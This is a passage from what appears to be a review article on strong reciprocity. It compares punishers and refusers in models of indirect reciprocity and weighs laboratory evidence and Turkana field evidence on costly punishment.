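| 0.4 | 30% | (not stable) | −0.65 |

In a population of defectors, everyone gets 0. In the lower two rows, punishers keep one another cooperating but are worse off than if nobody cooperated.

Punishment can be the best stable option when the penalty is milder. With p = 2 instead of 4, this happens when q is between 3/7 and 1/2, because punishing yields more than universal defection above 3/7 and refusal is better above 1/2. If p is 2.5 or more, there is no such range. Whenever refusers are stable, they earn more than punishers would, for any k and p.

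Average payoff does not determine whether a strategy can resist invasion, and Ohtsuki and colleagues acknowledge that a population may be stuck with an inefficient norm for a long time. But they also simulated a group of refusers and a group of punishers, whose members sometimes compared payoffs with someone in the other group and moved if they would do better there. The more efficient norm quickly took over. This is a problem for defences of strong reciprocity that rely on competition between groups. Such competition may favour groups of punishers over groups of defectors, but where reputations are reliable enough for refusal to work, it should favour groups of refusers over both.

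### Free-riders who go unnoticed

In that model, wrong opinions are as likely to harm a cooperator as to benefit a free-rider. Murase (2025), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, dropped this symmetry and so reached a more favourable view of punishment. Free-riders have a reason to hide what they do, while people who help want others to notice.

Murase therefore assumes that observers mistake a refusal for help with probability ε, and never mistake help for a refusal. Refusers are now stable if

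q(1 − ε)b > c,

and punishers are stable if

q(1 − ε)(b + p) > c and q(b + p) > k.

Suppose that reputations are almost perfectly reliable, except that observers miss some free-riding. With b = 2, c = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 4, observers have to notice more than half of all free-riding for refusers to be stable, but only more than a sixth for punishers, because a severe penalty deters people even if they would probably get away with free-riding. Punishers' average payoff is still close to b − c = 1, the same as for refusers, because nearly everybody cooperates and has a good name, so punishers rarely have to punish.

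Murase keeps q(1 − ε) at 0.5 and varies q and ε to show that the type of error matters. In the next table, q and ε vary this way, with b = 1.5 and the other values unchanged. Refusers are unstable in all three rows because 0.5 × 1.5 is less than 1, but punishers are stable in all three.

| Reliability q | Free-riding that observers notice | Average payoff among punishers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 90% | −0.61 |
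| 0.71 | 71% | −0.23 |
| 0.90 | 56% | 0.25 |

Punishment is ruinous in the top row, where most errors are bad opinions of people who behaved well. In the bottom row, most errors are failures to detect free-riding, and punishment leaves everyone better off than if everyone defected.

Errors of both kinds, and accidents too, make refusal harder to sustain. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues find that refusers are stable if

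b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)].

If each kind of error occurs 5 per cent of the time, a benefit of 1.23 times the cost is enough. At 10 per cent each, the benefit must be 1.54 times the cost. Wrong opinions count double because some people who helped lose a good reputation and some who did not help gain one.

The threshold is the same for both rules, which is surprising because stern judging is usually the more successful of the two in simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it does better because people who depart from it lose more on average. Another of the leading eight rules tolerates the most error. Under that rule, a bad person cannot restore his good name by anything he does to another bad person, so a bad name lasts longer, which raises V. If a fifth of opinions are wrong and there are no other errors, this rule needs a benefit of 1.43 times the cost, compared with 1.67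 for simple standing.

### When reputations are unknown

Observers may also lack information. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) compare two ways this can happen and find that they have quite different effects.

In one version, observers miss some of what donors do, and a donor keeps his old reputation when nobody sees his act. This does not change which norms are stable. If observers see only one act in four, a good reputation lasts four times as long and is worth four times as much, but each act is only a quarter as likely to affect it, so the two changes cancel out. The result assumes that people stay in the population long enough for others to rate them many times, and that everyone sees the same acts. It fails if people form their opinions separately.

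In the other version, a recipient's reputation is known only with probability q. The rest of the time nobody knows it, including those who will judge the donor. For everyone to cooperate, donors have to help strangers of this kind as well as people with a good name. Refusers are then stable under the same condition that kept defectors out in Nowak and Sigmund's model of image scoring:

qb > c.

If donors punish bad people instead of refusing them, a bad name also exposes its owner to a loss of p whenever people know about it. Punishers are then stable if

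q(b + p) > max{c, k}.

With b = 2, c = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 4, the first condition requires q to be above 0.5. The second requires 6q to be above 1, so q only has to be above about 0.17. A population of punishers can therefore keep cooperating when almost five reputations in six are unknown. It also gets the full benefit of cooperation, because people treat anyone whose reputation is unknown as good, and nearly everyone whose reputation is known has a good one. Kim and Murase compare treating unknown people as good to the legal principle that a person is innocent until proven guilty.

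They then classify five kinds of failure by whether punishment makes up for them. The last column gives their verdicts, and the numbers come from their formulas with the same four values. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the failure does not occur.

| What goes wrong | Accuracy refusers need | Accuracy punishers need | Punishers' average payoff at 40% accuracy | Does punishment help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
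| Nobody sees an act, and the donor's old reputation stands | Any | Any | 1 | Not needed |
| Nobody knows the recipient's reputation | 50% | 17% | 1 | Yes |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | 50% | 17% | 1 | Yes |
| Observers give the donor a reputation at random | 50% | 17% | −0.65 | No |
| A donor means to help and fails | 50% | Any | −1.44 | No |

Punishment helps when errors in reputation let free-riders escape, because a heavier penalty makes up for a lower chance of detection. But it does harm when those errors give cooperators a bad reputation, because punishers then punish one another. Kim and Murase conclude that punishment works well only if people seldom have to carry it out.

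Accidents, shown in the bottom row, protected Panchanathan and Boyd's shunners from unconditional cooperators, but among punishers each accident causes a loss of k + p. At 40 per cent accuracy, accidents are so common that punishing is far worse than giving up on cooperation.

All these results assume that everyone agrees about reputations, including whose are unknown. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran simulations in which people kept separate opinions, and both refusers and punishers needed enough gossip to restore agreement. Murase suspects that punishment may be especially useful when people disagree, because free-riders do not usually give up anything to punish somebody, so punishing could help others tell them from people who are acting against a free-rider. Nobody has yet tested this in a model of the same kind.

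### When there is nobody to punish

If punishers do best when they hardly ever punish, selection rarely acts against people who would never punish. Sasaki and Uchida, in their paper on integrated strong reciprocity, examine the extreme case where nobody makes mistakes. Their standard strong reciprocators help people with a good reputation and punish people with a bad one. Any departure from this behaviour gives a person a bad reputation.

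Under this rule, unconditional cooperators get a bad reputation for helping defectors, as long as there are defectors in the population. With Sasaki and Uchida's illustrative values of b = 3, c = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 1.5, strong reciprocators displace defectors once they make up more than 12.5 per cent of the population. But once the defectors have gone, unconditional cooperators keep their good reputation and both types earn b − c = 2, so the population is open to drift and indirect invasion. If keeping track of reputations lowers strong reciprocators' payoff by even a small amount d, unconditional cooperators earn d more and spread by selection rather than drift, and universal defection is the only possible outcome.

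Refusers have the same weakness when judging others takes effort, as Sasaki and colleagues pointed out.

The collapse also depends on the absence of mistakes. If a few people always have a bad name by accident, unconditional cooperators keep giving themselves away by helping them. The conditions of Glynatsi and colleagues show how much this matters. Among punishers, a lone unconditional cooperator who meets someone with a bad name loses c instead of k, and usually also loses a good name worth b + p. Averaged over all the people it meets, it falls behind by

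μ[c − k + q(b + p)].

With b = 2, c = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 4, and one opinion in a hundred wrong, the punishers' lead is 0.064 per turn as donor. They could therefore resist unconditional cooperators even if watching others reduced their payoff by 0.06 each such turn. If only one opinion in a thousand is wrong, the lead falls to 0.0065. Refusers who use simple standing have a lead of only μc, which is 0.01 when one opinion in a hundred is wrong, because that rule lets people help a free-rider without losing their good name. A reward for punishing, where it exists, therefore protects punishers more than a shield protects refusers.

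### Passing help on

Sasaki and Uchida's own solution adds a habit of passing help on, and it does not rely on mistakes. Anyone who received help in the previous round helps the next person, whoever that is. Only those who were not helped look at reputations, and they help good people and punish bad ones.

This habit sometimes benefits defectors, so a population of these reciprocators can never keep defectors out altogether. The two types can, however, settle into a stable mixture. If reciprocators only refuse bad people and don't punish them, their share of the mixture is

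(b − 2c)/(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the share of reciprocators is one half and the average payoff is 0.75. Adding punishment with k = 0.5 and p = 1.5 raises the share to about 70 per cent and the average payoff to 1.13. If b falls to 2, defectors take over without punishment. Adding punishment with k = 0.5 and p = 4 then makes a mixture possible, with 79 per cent reciprocators and an average payoff of 0.61.

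Punishment also makes it harder for reciprocators to get started. Without punishment, and with b = 3, they spread even when rare, but with punishment they die out unless they make up more than about 18 per cent of the population.

Unconditional cooperators cannot spread while some defectors remain. Both types have a bad name, so others treat them identically, but cooperators also lose c each time they are donors. Defectors do exactly as well as reciprocators in the stable mixture, so a cooperator is c behind both. A small d no longer causes a collapse either. With b = 3, k = 0.5 and p = 1.5, a d of 0.1 lowers the reciprocators' share from 70 to 64 per cent, and the mixture survives until d reaches about 0.27. People who follow some other conditional rule, such as punishing those with a good name, also get a bad name and lose d, so they do worse than plain defectors.

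Sasaki and Uchida call punishment "productive" in this model because it raises the average payoff above that of the same population without punishment. This is a weak comparison. Where mistakes are rare and everyone agrees about reputations, refusers who use simple standing would earn nearly b − c. In the example with b = 3, that is nearly 2, compared with 1.13 in the mixture.

The assessment rule is also very demanding. To judge a donor, observers must know whether he received help in the previous round, the recipient's reputation and what the donor then did. A single departure from the rule earns him a bad name. Sasaki and Uchida leave errors of judgement to later work. Punishers do badly in other models when cooperators get a bad name by mistake, so the mixture may be less productive or less stable when observers make errors.

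### Punishing without witnesses

Donors in these models do not know whether anybody is watching. That matters for strong reciprocity, because a person who does know will do better than one who punishes every free-rider. He earns a good reputation by punishing in front of witnesses, and saves k by not punishing when there are none.

A strong reciprocator can still do better than this if people often misjudge whether they are alone. Suppose that in a population of punishers b = 2, k = 0.5 and p = 4, and others see half of what each person does. By Kim and Murase's reasoning, a good reputation lasts twice as long as it would under constant observation, so it is worth 12 instead of 6. Someone who skips a punishment because he thinks nobody can see him saves 0.5, but loses 12 if he is wrong. He gains on average only if he is right more than about 96 per cent of the time. In a camp where people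 overhear one another and gossip, few could be that sure, so someone whose anger made him punish regardless would lose little by it. Where people can reliably stay anonymous, he would lose k every time he punished.

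## Evidence from experiments and small-scale societies

Economists have tested whether people punish when they have nothing to gain by it, using anonymous games played for real money. These games can rule out some motives and test the models' assumptions about observers, such as that observers excuse someone who refuses to help a free-rider. Because the games measure how people behave now, they can't show whether punishers in the distant past had more children than their neighbours.

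### Punishing strangers in anonymous games

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known of these experiments in 2002. Their 240 students played a public goods game in groups of four. In every round, each student received 20 units of money and could put any amount into a common project, which paid each member 0.4 for every unit contributed. Each unit therefore cost its contributor 0.6 but increased the group's total by 0.6. In half of the rounds, students could then see what the others had contributed and give up one unit to take three away from any of them. The experimenters changed the groups between rounds so that no two students met twice. As Elster (2005) points out, this removed any incentive to punish in order to build a reputation.

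About 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, mostly targeting people who had contributed less than average. The possibility of punishment immediately raised contributions from a little over half of the money to nearly 60 per cent. Contributions then rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it. Free-riders who began to contribute more did so in other groups, so the benefit went to people the punisher would never meet.

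Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, discuss this result alongside many others. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Responders usually reject offers of less than 20 per cent, giving up money to deprive an unfair proposer of more. Their behaviour changed little or not at all when an experimenter in Indonesia raised the sum to three months' income. In some experiments, even the experimenters could not see what any individual had done, and many subjects still gave up money to repay kindness or punish unfairness.

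People other than students also punish at a cost to themselves. Researchers who took such games to fifteen diverse populations found some costly punishment of unequal shares in every one, though the amount varied greatly. People also punish when their targets will not learn of it until the session is over, too late to change how anyone behaves.

Strong evidence shows that many people, though not all, will punish strangers even when doing so leaves them worse off and they can expect no repayment. Few critics of strong reciprocity dispute this finding, but they do dispute how to interpret it.

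### The misfiring hypothesis

Many biologists and evolutionary psychologists think that the punishers in these experiments are acting on instincts that evolved under different conditions. Our ancestors lived in small groups, met the same people again and again, and heard about most of what their neighbours did. Punishing a cheat often benefited the punisher, because the cheat behaved better afterwards or because onlookers remembered. People who inherited the tendency to punish would also do so in a laboratory, where neither happens. Direct and indirect reciprocity would then explain why the tendency evolved, and punishing an anonymous stranger would be a mistaken application of it.

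Fehr and Henrich reject this explanation. They argue that if the instincts misfired, people would behave in much the same way whether or not they had a future with someone, and whether or not anyone could identify them. Experiments show otherwise:

- When the same people stayed together and could punish one another, they contributed 95 per cent of their money. When the groups kept changing, they contributed between 60 and 70 per cent.
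- Subjects played ten ultimatum games, each against a new opponent, with and without a visible record of the offers they had rejected. With a record, 82 per cent of responders held out for more, and they did so from the first game. No responder settled for significantly less.
- When experimenters made rewarding and punishing five times as expensive, subjects did less of both immediately, before they could have learned by trial and error.
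- A single responder rejected an offer of 20 per cent with a probability of 0.8. When five people had the same offer in front of them and any one of them could accept it, the probability fell to 0.15.

In the last experiment, a rejection hurt the proposer only if all the other responders rejected the offer too. Responders who expected the others to reject it rejected it as often as a lone responder did. They wanted to punish, but only if it would work, much like the punishers in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, who first find out whether others will join them.

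These results refute the crude version of the hypothesis, in which people can't tell a stranger from a neighbour, but they are all consistent with a more careful version. In that version, people do estimate the chance that their conduct will become known, but selection has made them cautious because mistakes did them so much harm. In the example at the end of the previous section, a person was better off skipping a punishment only if he was about 96 per cent sure that nobody could see him. If the punisher's loss from punishing were five times as large, 79 per cent would be enough. A cautious person would punish more when watched and less when the loss was larger, and would still sometimes punish in a laboratory cubicle.

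Fehr and Henrich anticipate this argument. After a series of one-shot games, they asked 120 subjects whether they had believed the instructions, and 96 per cent said they had assumed both that they would keep meeting new people and that nobody would learn who they were. But what people believe on reflection may not be what sets off their anger. Fehr and Henrich reply that nobody can test a mechanism that nobody can specify, which is a fair complaint about many statements of the hypothesis.

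They also reply that the stakes in ancestral life ranged from an ounce of meat to fighting off a predator, and that some acquaintances soon moved away, so selection should have produced people who could stop cooperating altogether when a relationship had no future. This is plausible, but it assumes that ancestral people could reliably recognise such relationships. If they were usually unsure, being quick to anger would have served them better.

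They also point out that monkeys and apes live in small groups and deal repeatedly with unrelated animals, yet nobody has seen anything close to strong reciprocity in them, even in zoos that keep them in unnaturally large groups. This is a problem for the view that repeated meetings are enough to produce strong reciprocity. It is less of a problem for explanations based on reputation, since monkeys cannot tell one another how a third monkey behaved.

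Supporters of the hypothesis also have experimental evidence. Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues reasoned that if people punish to protect themselves from being cheated in future, a partner's treatment of others should matter only as a clue to how that partner will treat them. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where they did the work, once participants had good information that a partner would not cheat them, they stopped responding to news that the partner had cheated others, whereas strong reciprocators should have kept responding. *When Punishment Pays* reaches a similar view from simulations of repeated games.

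Some behavior that economists count as norm enforcement may also be a contest over rank. *Punishment* describes a proposal that people reject low offers in the ultimatum game to avoid being seen as subordinate, and notes that punishment in men is linked to testosterone. If that is right, a rejected offer is a poor guide to whether the responder would punish someone for cheating a third person.

The experiments are therefore strong evidence against clumsy instincts but do not rule out cautious ones. They do not favour competition between groups over reciprocity as the origin of the disposition to punish, because both would produce people who get angry at cheats but take account of what punishing costs and who is watching. A better test would measure how punishment changes as people become more certain that they are alone. If it fell towards zero, strong reciprocity would be doubtful even as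 a description of behaviour.

### Punishing people who contribute

Fehr and Gächter's students mostly punished free-riders, but students elsewhere often punish contributors as well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. They used the payoffs described above but kept each group of four together for ten rounds. Nobody learned who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when its target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

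In some cities, students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The amount of antisocial punishment varied greatly between cities, much more than the punishment of free-riders did. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
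| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. Across all 16, cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions in the punishment game, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Most of the earlier research came from the United States and Western Europe, where antisocial punishment is rare, so it made punishment look more beneficial than it is.

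Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. A free-rider who has just been punished does not know who did it, but can guess that it was a high contributor, and retaliates. Students who had been punished in one round punished contributors more in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people are more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. This correlation does not establish a cause, because the study covered only 16 cities and they differ in many other ways.

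Because the groups stayed together, a student who punished someone could gain if the target contributed more in later rounds. The experiment therefore cannot isolate punishment by people who expect no benefit from it. It bears more directly on the models in which only free-riders are punished. Rand and Nowak removed that restriction and found that punishment no longer favoured cooperation, and Herrmann and colleagues' results show that the restriction is unrealistic for much of the world. There is strong evidence that willingness to punish does not guarantee cooperation. Whether punishment helps or harms cooperation depends on norms about whom to punish, which themselves need to be explained.

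### Whether punishers earn a better name

In the previous section's models, costly punishment can last only if observers think better of punishers than of people who don't punish, and if that better reputation is worth more than k. Barclay (2006), in *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment*, tested the first condition in four studies of Canadian undergraduates.

In a pilot, 52 students played five rounds with a conspicuous free-rider, then rated punishers as more trustworthy, more committed to the group and worthier of respect than non-punishers, but no nicer. In the other studies, students played the public goods game and then decided how much of $10 in experimental currency to entrust to each of the others. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the recipient could return any amount.

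| Study | Students | Rounds before the trust decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 1 | No difference in trust between punishers and non-punishers |
| 3 | 27 | 5 | Punishers trusted more |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | Justified punishers trusted more, unjustified punishers less |

In studies 2 and 3 the other "players" were computer programs, which let Barclay hold contributions constant. Fifteen of the 22 students in study 2 entrusted the same amount to the punisher and to the contributor who never punished. In study 3, after the students had watched a persistent free-rider give way, 11 of the 27 entrusted different amounts to the two, and nine of those 11 entrusted more to the punisher. Only students who had punished heavily themselves showed this preference.

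Study 4 used real groups, in which punishment could be fair or spiteful. Barclay counted punishment as justified if the target was the group's lowest contributor and the punisher had contributed more. Justified punishers received more trust, and people who punished in other ways received less. Justified punishers also earned about as much as other members of their group, which suggests that the extra trust covered what they had spent on punishing. But with only 60 students, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest loss. When Barclay left out the lowest contributor in each group, the extra trust fell just short of statistical significance.

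Punishers also risked retaliation. Students in study 4 could see who had punished them, and of the 113 acts of punishment, 23 were immediate retaliation for an earlier one and another six were delayed retaliation. The real cost of punishing, k, was therefore higher than the fee the experimenter charged.

Jillian Jordan, David Rand and colleagues reported stronger results in *Nature* in 2016. They studied third-party punishment, in which someone punishes selfishness that did them no harm. In their theory, people who have good reasons to be trustworthy also lose less by punishing, so punishing can signal trustworthiness. Their experiments supported this. Participants trusted punishers more, and punishers deserved that trust, returning more of the money that others sent them. According to Medical News Today's summary, the reputational benefits of punishing outweigh the initial loss. But when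 bystanders could help the victim instead, fewer of them punished, and those who did gained less trust.

Other studies found less support for punishers. In *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008), Toko Kiyonari and Barclay report three experiments in which people could punish and reward one another, and also respond to how others had done so. People supported those who rewarded cooperators, but neither rewarded punishers nor punished non-punishers. They did not approve of punishers more than non-punishers, even when the non-punishers were plainly unwilling to enforce anything. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, cites further work in which people considered punishers aggressive and liked them less than second-order free-riders.

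These findings conflict less than they seem to, because trusting a punisher with money can benefit the truster, while rewarding a punisher leaves the giver worse off and so raises the same second-order problem again. Barclay's students behaved accordingly. They sent more money to the punisher in study 3, but when they later had to divide money that a punisher had apparently sent them, they returned no more than they did to a non-punisher.

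Laboratory experiments provide very little evidence that people punish those who fail to punish. Barclay found no clear case of it in study 4, and the programmed non-punisher in study 3 suffered no more than the programmed punisher did. In Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman's *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (2006), subjects could punish one another for punishing, and many punished the enforcers. These results are evidence against Fowler's model and others in which second-order punishment sustains punishers. In several experiments that Mathew reviews, subjects solve the second-order problem more reliably when everyone pays into a fund for a central enforcer, but such an enforcer is an institution, not a strong reciprocator.

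Moderate evidence suggests that people who punish clear and persistent free-riders gain some trust. The evidence that this gain exceeds the loss is weaker. Barclay's comparison also falls short of what the theory needs, because his non-punishers had no way to refuse the free-rider. His punishers only had to earn a better reputation than people who did nothing, which is easier than earning a better one than refusers, as Glynatsi and colleagues' punishers must.

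### Choosing between punishment and refusal

If refusing to help free-riders takes fewer resources than punishing them and disciplines them just as well, people who can do both should give up punishing. Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski tested this in a 2006 paper in *Nature*. Their subjects alternated between a public goods game and an indirect reciprocity game, in which they saw how someone had behaved and then chose whether to help that person. Some subjects could also pay to punish others after the public goods game.

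When people could also refuse to help free-riders, they punished much less. The remaining punishment fell on the worst free-riders, who were punished more heavily than when punishment was the only sanction. Contributions rose, and people were also better off because they spent less on punishing. When Rockenbach and Milinski let subjects choose their conditions, the subjects came to prefer having both sanctions to having reputation alone.

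Rockenbach and Milinski's subjects moved towards the groups with punishment, which complicates one argument against punishers. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated people moving between a group of refusers and a group of punishers, the refusers quickly won. The two results are compatible because the simulated punishers kept punishing people with undeserved bad reputations, whereas the real subjects mostly refused help and saved punishment for flagrant cases. Their behaviour fits Kim and Murase's conclusion fairly well, that punishment works best when people seldom have to carry it out.

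Ule and colleagues let donors help the recipient, pass, or pay to harm them in every encounter. Helping people who had been kind to others was the most profitable strategy when subjects could punish the unkind. When they could not, those who never helped anybody earned the most. A little punishment was enough to make this difference, although punishing itself earned little.

People thus replace most costly punishment with refusal to help when they can, as theorists of indirect reciprocity would expect, but they still punish sometimes, which those theorists would not expect. The evidence for the shift is fairly good, but it is less clear why some punishment remains. Subjects may have punished out of anger, regardless of gain, or because they thought a reputation for toughness would help them in later rounds. Experiments in which students play for an hour or two cannot settle whether this mixture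 of refusal and punishment would survive selection.

### Whether observers excuse a justified refusal

Refusing to help has its advantage over punishment only if observers consider the recipient's reputation as well as the act. Theorists call knowledge of the act first-order information and knowledge of the recipient's reputation second-order information. Image scorers use only first-order information, whereas followers of any of the leading eight norms use both kinds.

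Experiments disagree about which of these people resemble. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, review them:

- Milinski and colleagues told some donors only how a person had treated others, and told other donors how those others had behaved as well. The extra knowledge did not make people more forgiving towards someone who had refused a defector.
- Ule and colleagues let donors buy second-order information for a small fee. Among those who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied on first-order information alone as used both.
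- Swakman and colleagues also charged for it. Their subjects used it mainly to judge refusals, and helped people who had refused a bad recipient more often than people who had refused a good one.
- Bolton and colleagues found the most cooperation when donors had both kinds of information. Here too, a justified refuser was likelier to get help than an unjustified one.

Tateishi and Imada ran one of the largest experiments, asking 604 people in Japan to judge donors in 16 hypothetical encounters. Each recipient had helped in either all or none of the previous five rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated a donor about 16 points lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one. They saw refusing a bad recipient as justified and rated it roughly neutral. They generally thought well of donors who helped, and the recipient's record changed those ratings by only four points.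 Yamamoto and colleagues had earlier found nearly the same pattern with a similar method.

Tateishi and Imada expected people to care about the recipient's reputation mainly within their own group, because keeping track of everyone is hard. They divided participants into two groups by their taste in paintings. Group membership made a difference of about six points when the donor had helped, but no detectable difference when the donor had refused, so people excused refusals among outsiders as readily as among their own group.

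A neutral rating is less favorable than the leading eight norms prescribe, since under all of them a good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good. But in the simplest model of the previous section, refusing to help a bad person is still advantageous if it lowers one's chance of a good reputation by less than c/b, compared with helping. In Tateishi and Imada's scenarios, the benefit of help was three times its cost, which would allow a drop of up to a third. Ratings are not probabilities, so these data cannot show whether the actual drop is within that limit.

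The results also look more like simple standing than stern judging, because hardly anyone condemns a donor for helping a bad recipient. Unconditional cooperators therefore lose little reputation. Okada's analysis showed that this lets them coexist with discriminators when people form their opinions separately.

Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would themselves donate to each donor. The odds that they would were about three times as high for someone who had refused a good recipient as for someone who had refused a bad one, even though participants rated the second person more favorably. Tateishi and Imada say that the logic of indirect reciprocity cannot readily explain this. The result matters because a good reputation benefits a refuser only if it leads others to help him. However, the question was exploratory and the donations were hypothetical, whereas subjects in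 Swakman's and Bolton's experiments made real decisions and helped justified refusers more than unjustified ones.

When people know the facts, they distinguish a justified refusal to help from a selfish one. The evidence for this is fairly good, but the evidence that they make a similar distinction between acts of help is weak. They only partly excuse a justified refusal, and many will not pay even a small amount to find out whether a refusal was justified. Reputation therefore protects people who refuse with good reason, but less than the models assume.

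### Guala's challenge

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala distinguished two conclusions that economists had drawn from punishment experiments. On the narrow reading, the experiments measure a psychological tendency under controlled conditions. On the wide reading, they reproduce a mechanism that also keeps people cooperating in real life. Guala accepted the narrow reading but argued that economists lacked evidence for the wide one. He said it would require finding individuals outside the laboratory who punish free-riders on their own, even though doing so leaves them worse off, and that anthropologists had not found them in the small egalitarian societies that the theory is about.

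According to Guala, people in those societies mostly ridicule an offender, gossip about him or move away from him, all of which involve little risk or effort. When a group does resort to violence, its members usually agree on it first. Historians and economists who study shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation describe something similar. Communities coordinate punishment by appointing monitors and setting fines, so that no individual has to bear much of the burden. In a laboratory, by contrast, the experimenter lets every subject pay a fixed fee to harm a stranger and protects those who do so from retaliation.

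Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and the biologist Peter Richerson replied that experiments were meant to reveal the motives that make people cooperate and punish, not to serve as miniature societies. They added that how people behave in experiments predicts how they cooperate in the field. They also disputed the ethnography, arguing that disciplining defectors is essential to cooperation in small-scale societies without formal courts and is often costly to the punishers, even when they act together.

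This reply defends costly punishment only when it is coordinated, which concedes much of Guala's point. It is still disputed whether coordination reduces the burden on each punisher enough to eliminate the second-order problem. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model assumes that sharing the work greatly reduces this burden. Testing that assumption outside the model requires evidence from a society where people fight, shirk and punish without a state.

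### Cowards and deserters among the Turkana

The Turkana are about a million people in northern Kenya, many of them nomadic herders, with no central political authority. Sometimes a few hundred of their men join together to raid the cattle of neighbouring peoples. Each raider runs about a 1 per cent risk of death. The whole community benefits from successful raids, so a man does best for himself by turning back early or hanging back when the shooting starts.

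Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd collected a representative sample of 88 recent Turkana raids for *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011). The warriors were not kin and did not deal with one another from day to day. Some deserted or held back, and the community punished them, sometimes with a collective beating. A man's age mates carry out the beating and may also fine him. They are a close group, born within four to seven years of one another, who herd, raid and attend gatherings together. In the supplementary material to *Turkana warriors' call to arms* (2022), a later paper based on 54 battles, Mathew describes the raiding parties as voluntary, informal armies.

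According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew spent nine and a half months in the area between 2008 and 2010 and interviewed men in a town, because raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous. The accounts therefore come from memory, and the men may remember the rules better than the exceptions. The accounts show that punishment for cowardice occurs, but they don't directly show that it is what keeps men fighting. This is a reasonable inference, given that so many unrelated men accept so much danger.

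Mathew (2017) studied why the age mates punish cowards. She told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees another man behave like a coward on a raid. In different versions, the warrior punishes the coward properly, does nothing, punishes too harshly or punishes an innocent man. Listeners then answered seven questions, such as whether the warrior had done wrong and whether they would criticise him, punish him or refuse to help him. Seventy people heard the versions in which he punished properly or did nothing, and sixty heard the others.

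They disapproved far more of the man who did nothing than of the man who punished properly, and even more of harsh or mistaken punishment. They also tended to think it wrong to punish alone, without consulting others, or to punish from outside the group responsible for it. They found retaliation more acceptable against an unjust punisher than against a just one. When Mathew told 59 people a similar story about adultery, they again disapproved of the man who failed to act.

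Mathew's statistical tests appear to treat each listener's seven answers as independent observations, which exaggerates the precision of the results. This hardly matters for the comparison between proper punishment and inaction, because listeners judged the two so differently. The finding that people condemn excessive punishment more than inaction is less secure, and would be doubtful if each listener's seven answers were very similar.

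Turkana norms therefore lead people to hold it against a man if he leaves enforcement to others, which Kiyonari and Barclay's subjects would not do. Mathew suggests that such norms weaken in societies where police and courts discourage people from punishing one another, and that this is why experiments with students rarely find them. No one has yet shown this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat students' indifference as human nature.

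The Turkana disapproved of men in stories who failed to punish, but Mathew heard of no case in which anyone had actually sanctioned a man for this. She suggests that clear cases may be rare or hard to detect, or that the penalties may be too subtle to report, since it takes less to make a man join in a beating than to make him fight. The study shows that the Turkana hold the norm, but not how much a man loses by breaking it.

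The age mates also fit Gintis's definition of strong reciprocity poorly. They punish only after they have agreed to, and they punish someone they will go on living with, in front of people who would think less of them if they stayed away. Any of these conditions could make punishing benefit them. Strong reciprocity theory describes someone who punishes a shirker alone, whatever others think, but the Turkana would consider that person a wrongdoer. Mathew thinks the Turkana insist on collective punishment more because it makes the punishment legitimate than because it spreads the burden.

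There is thus good field evidence of coordinated punishment that takes effort and risk, and it refutes the strongest form of Guala's claim, that small societies do without costly punishment. Field evidence has not answered Guala's challenge about uncoordinated punishment by people with nothing to gain. Evidence from a single well-studied people can show that such a system is possible, but not how common it is or was.
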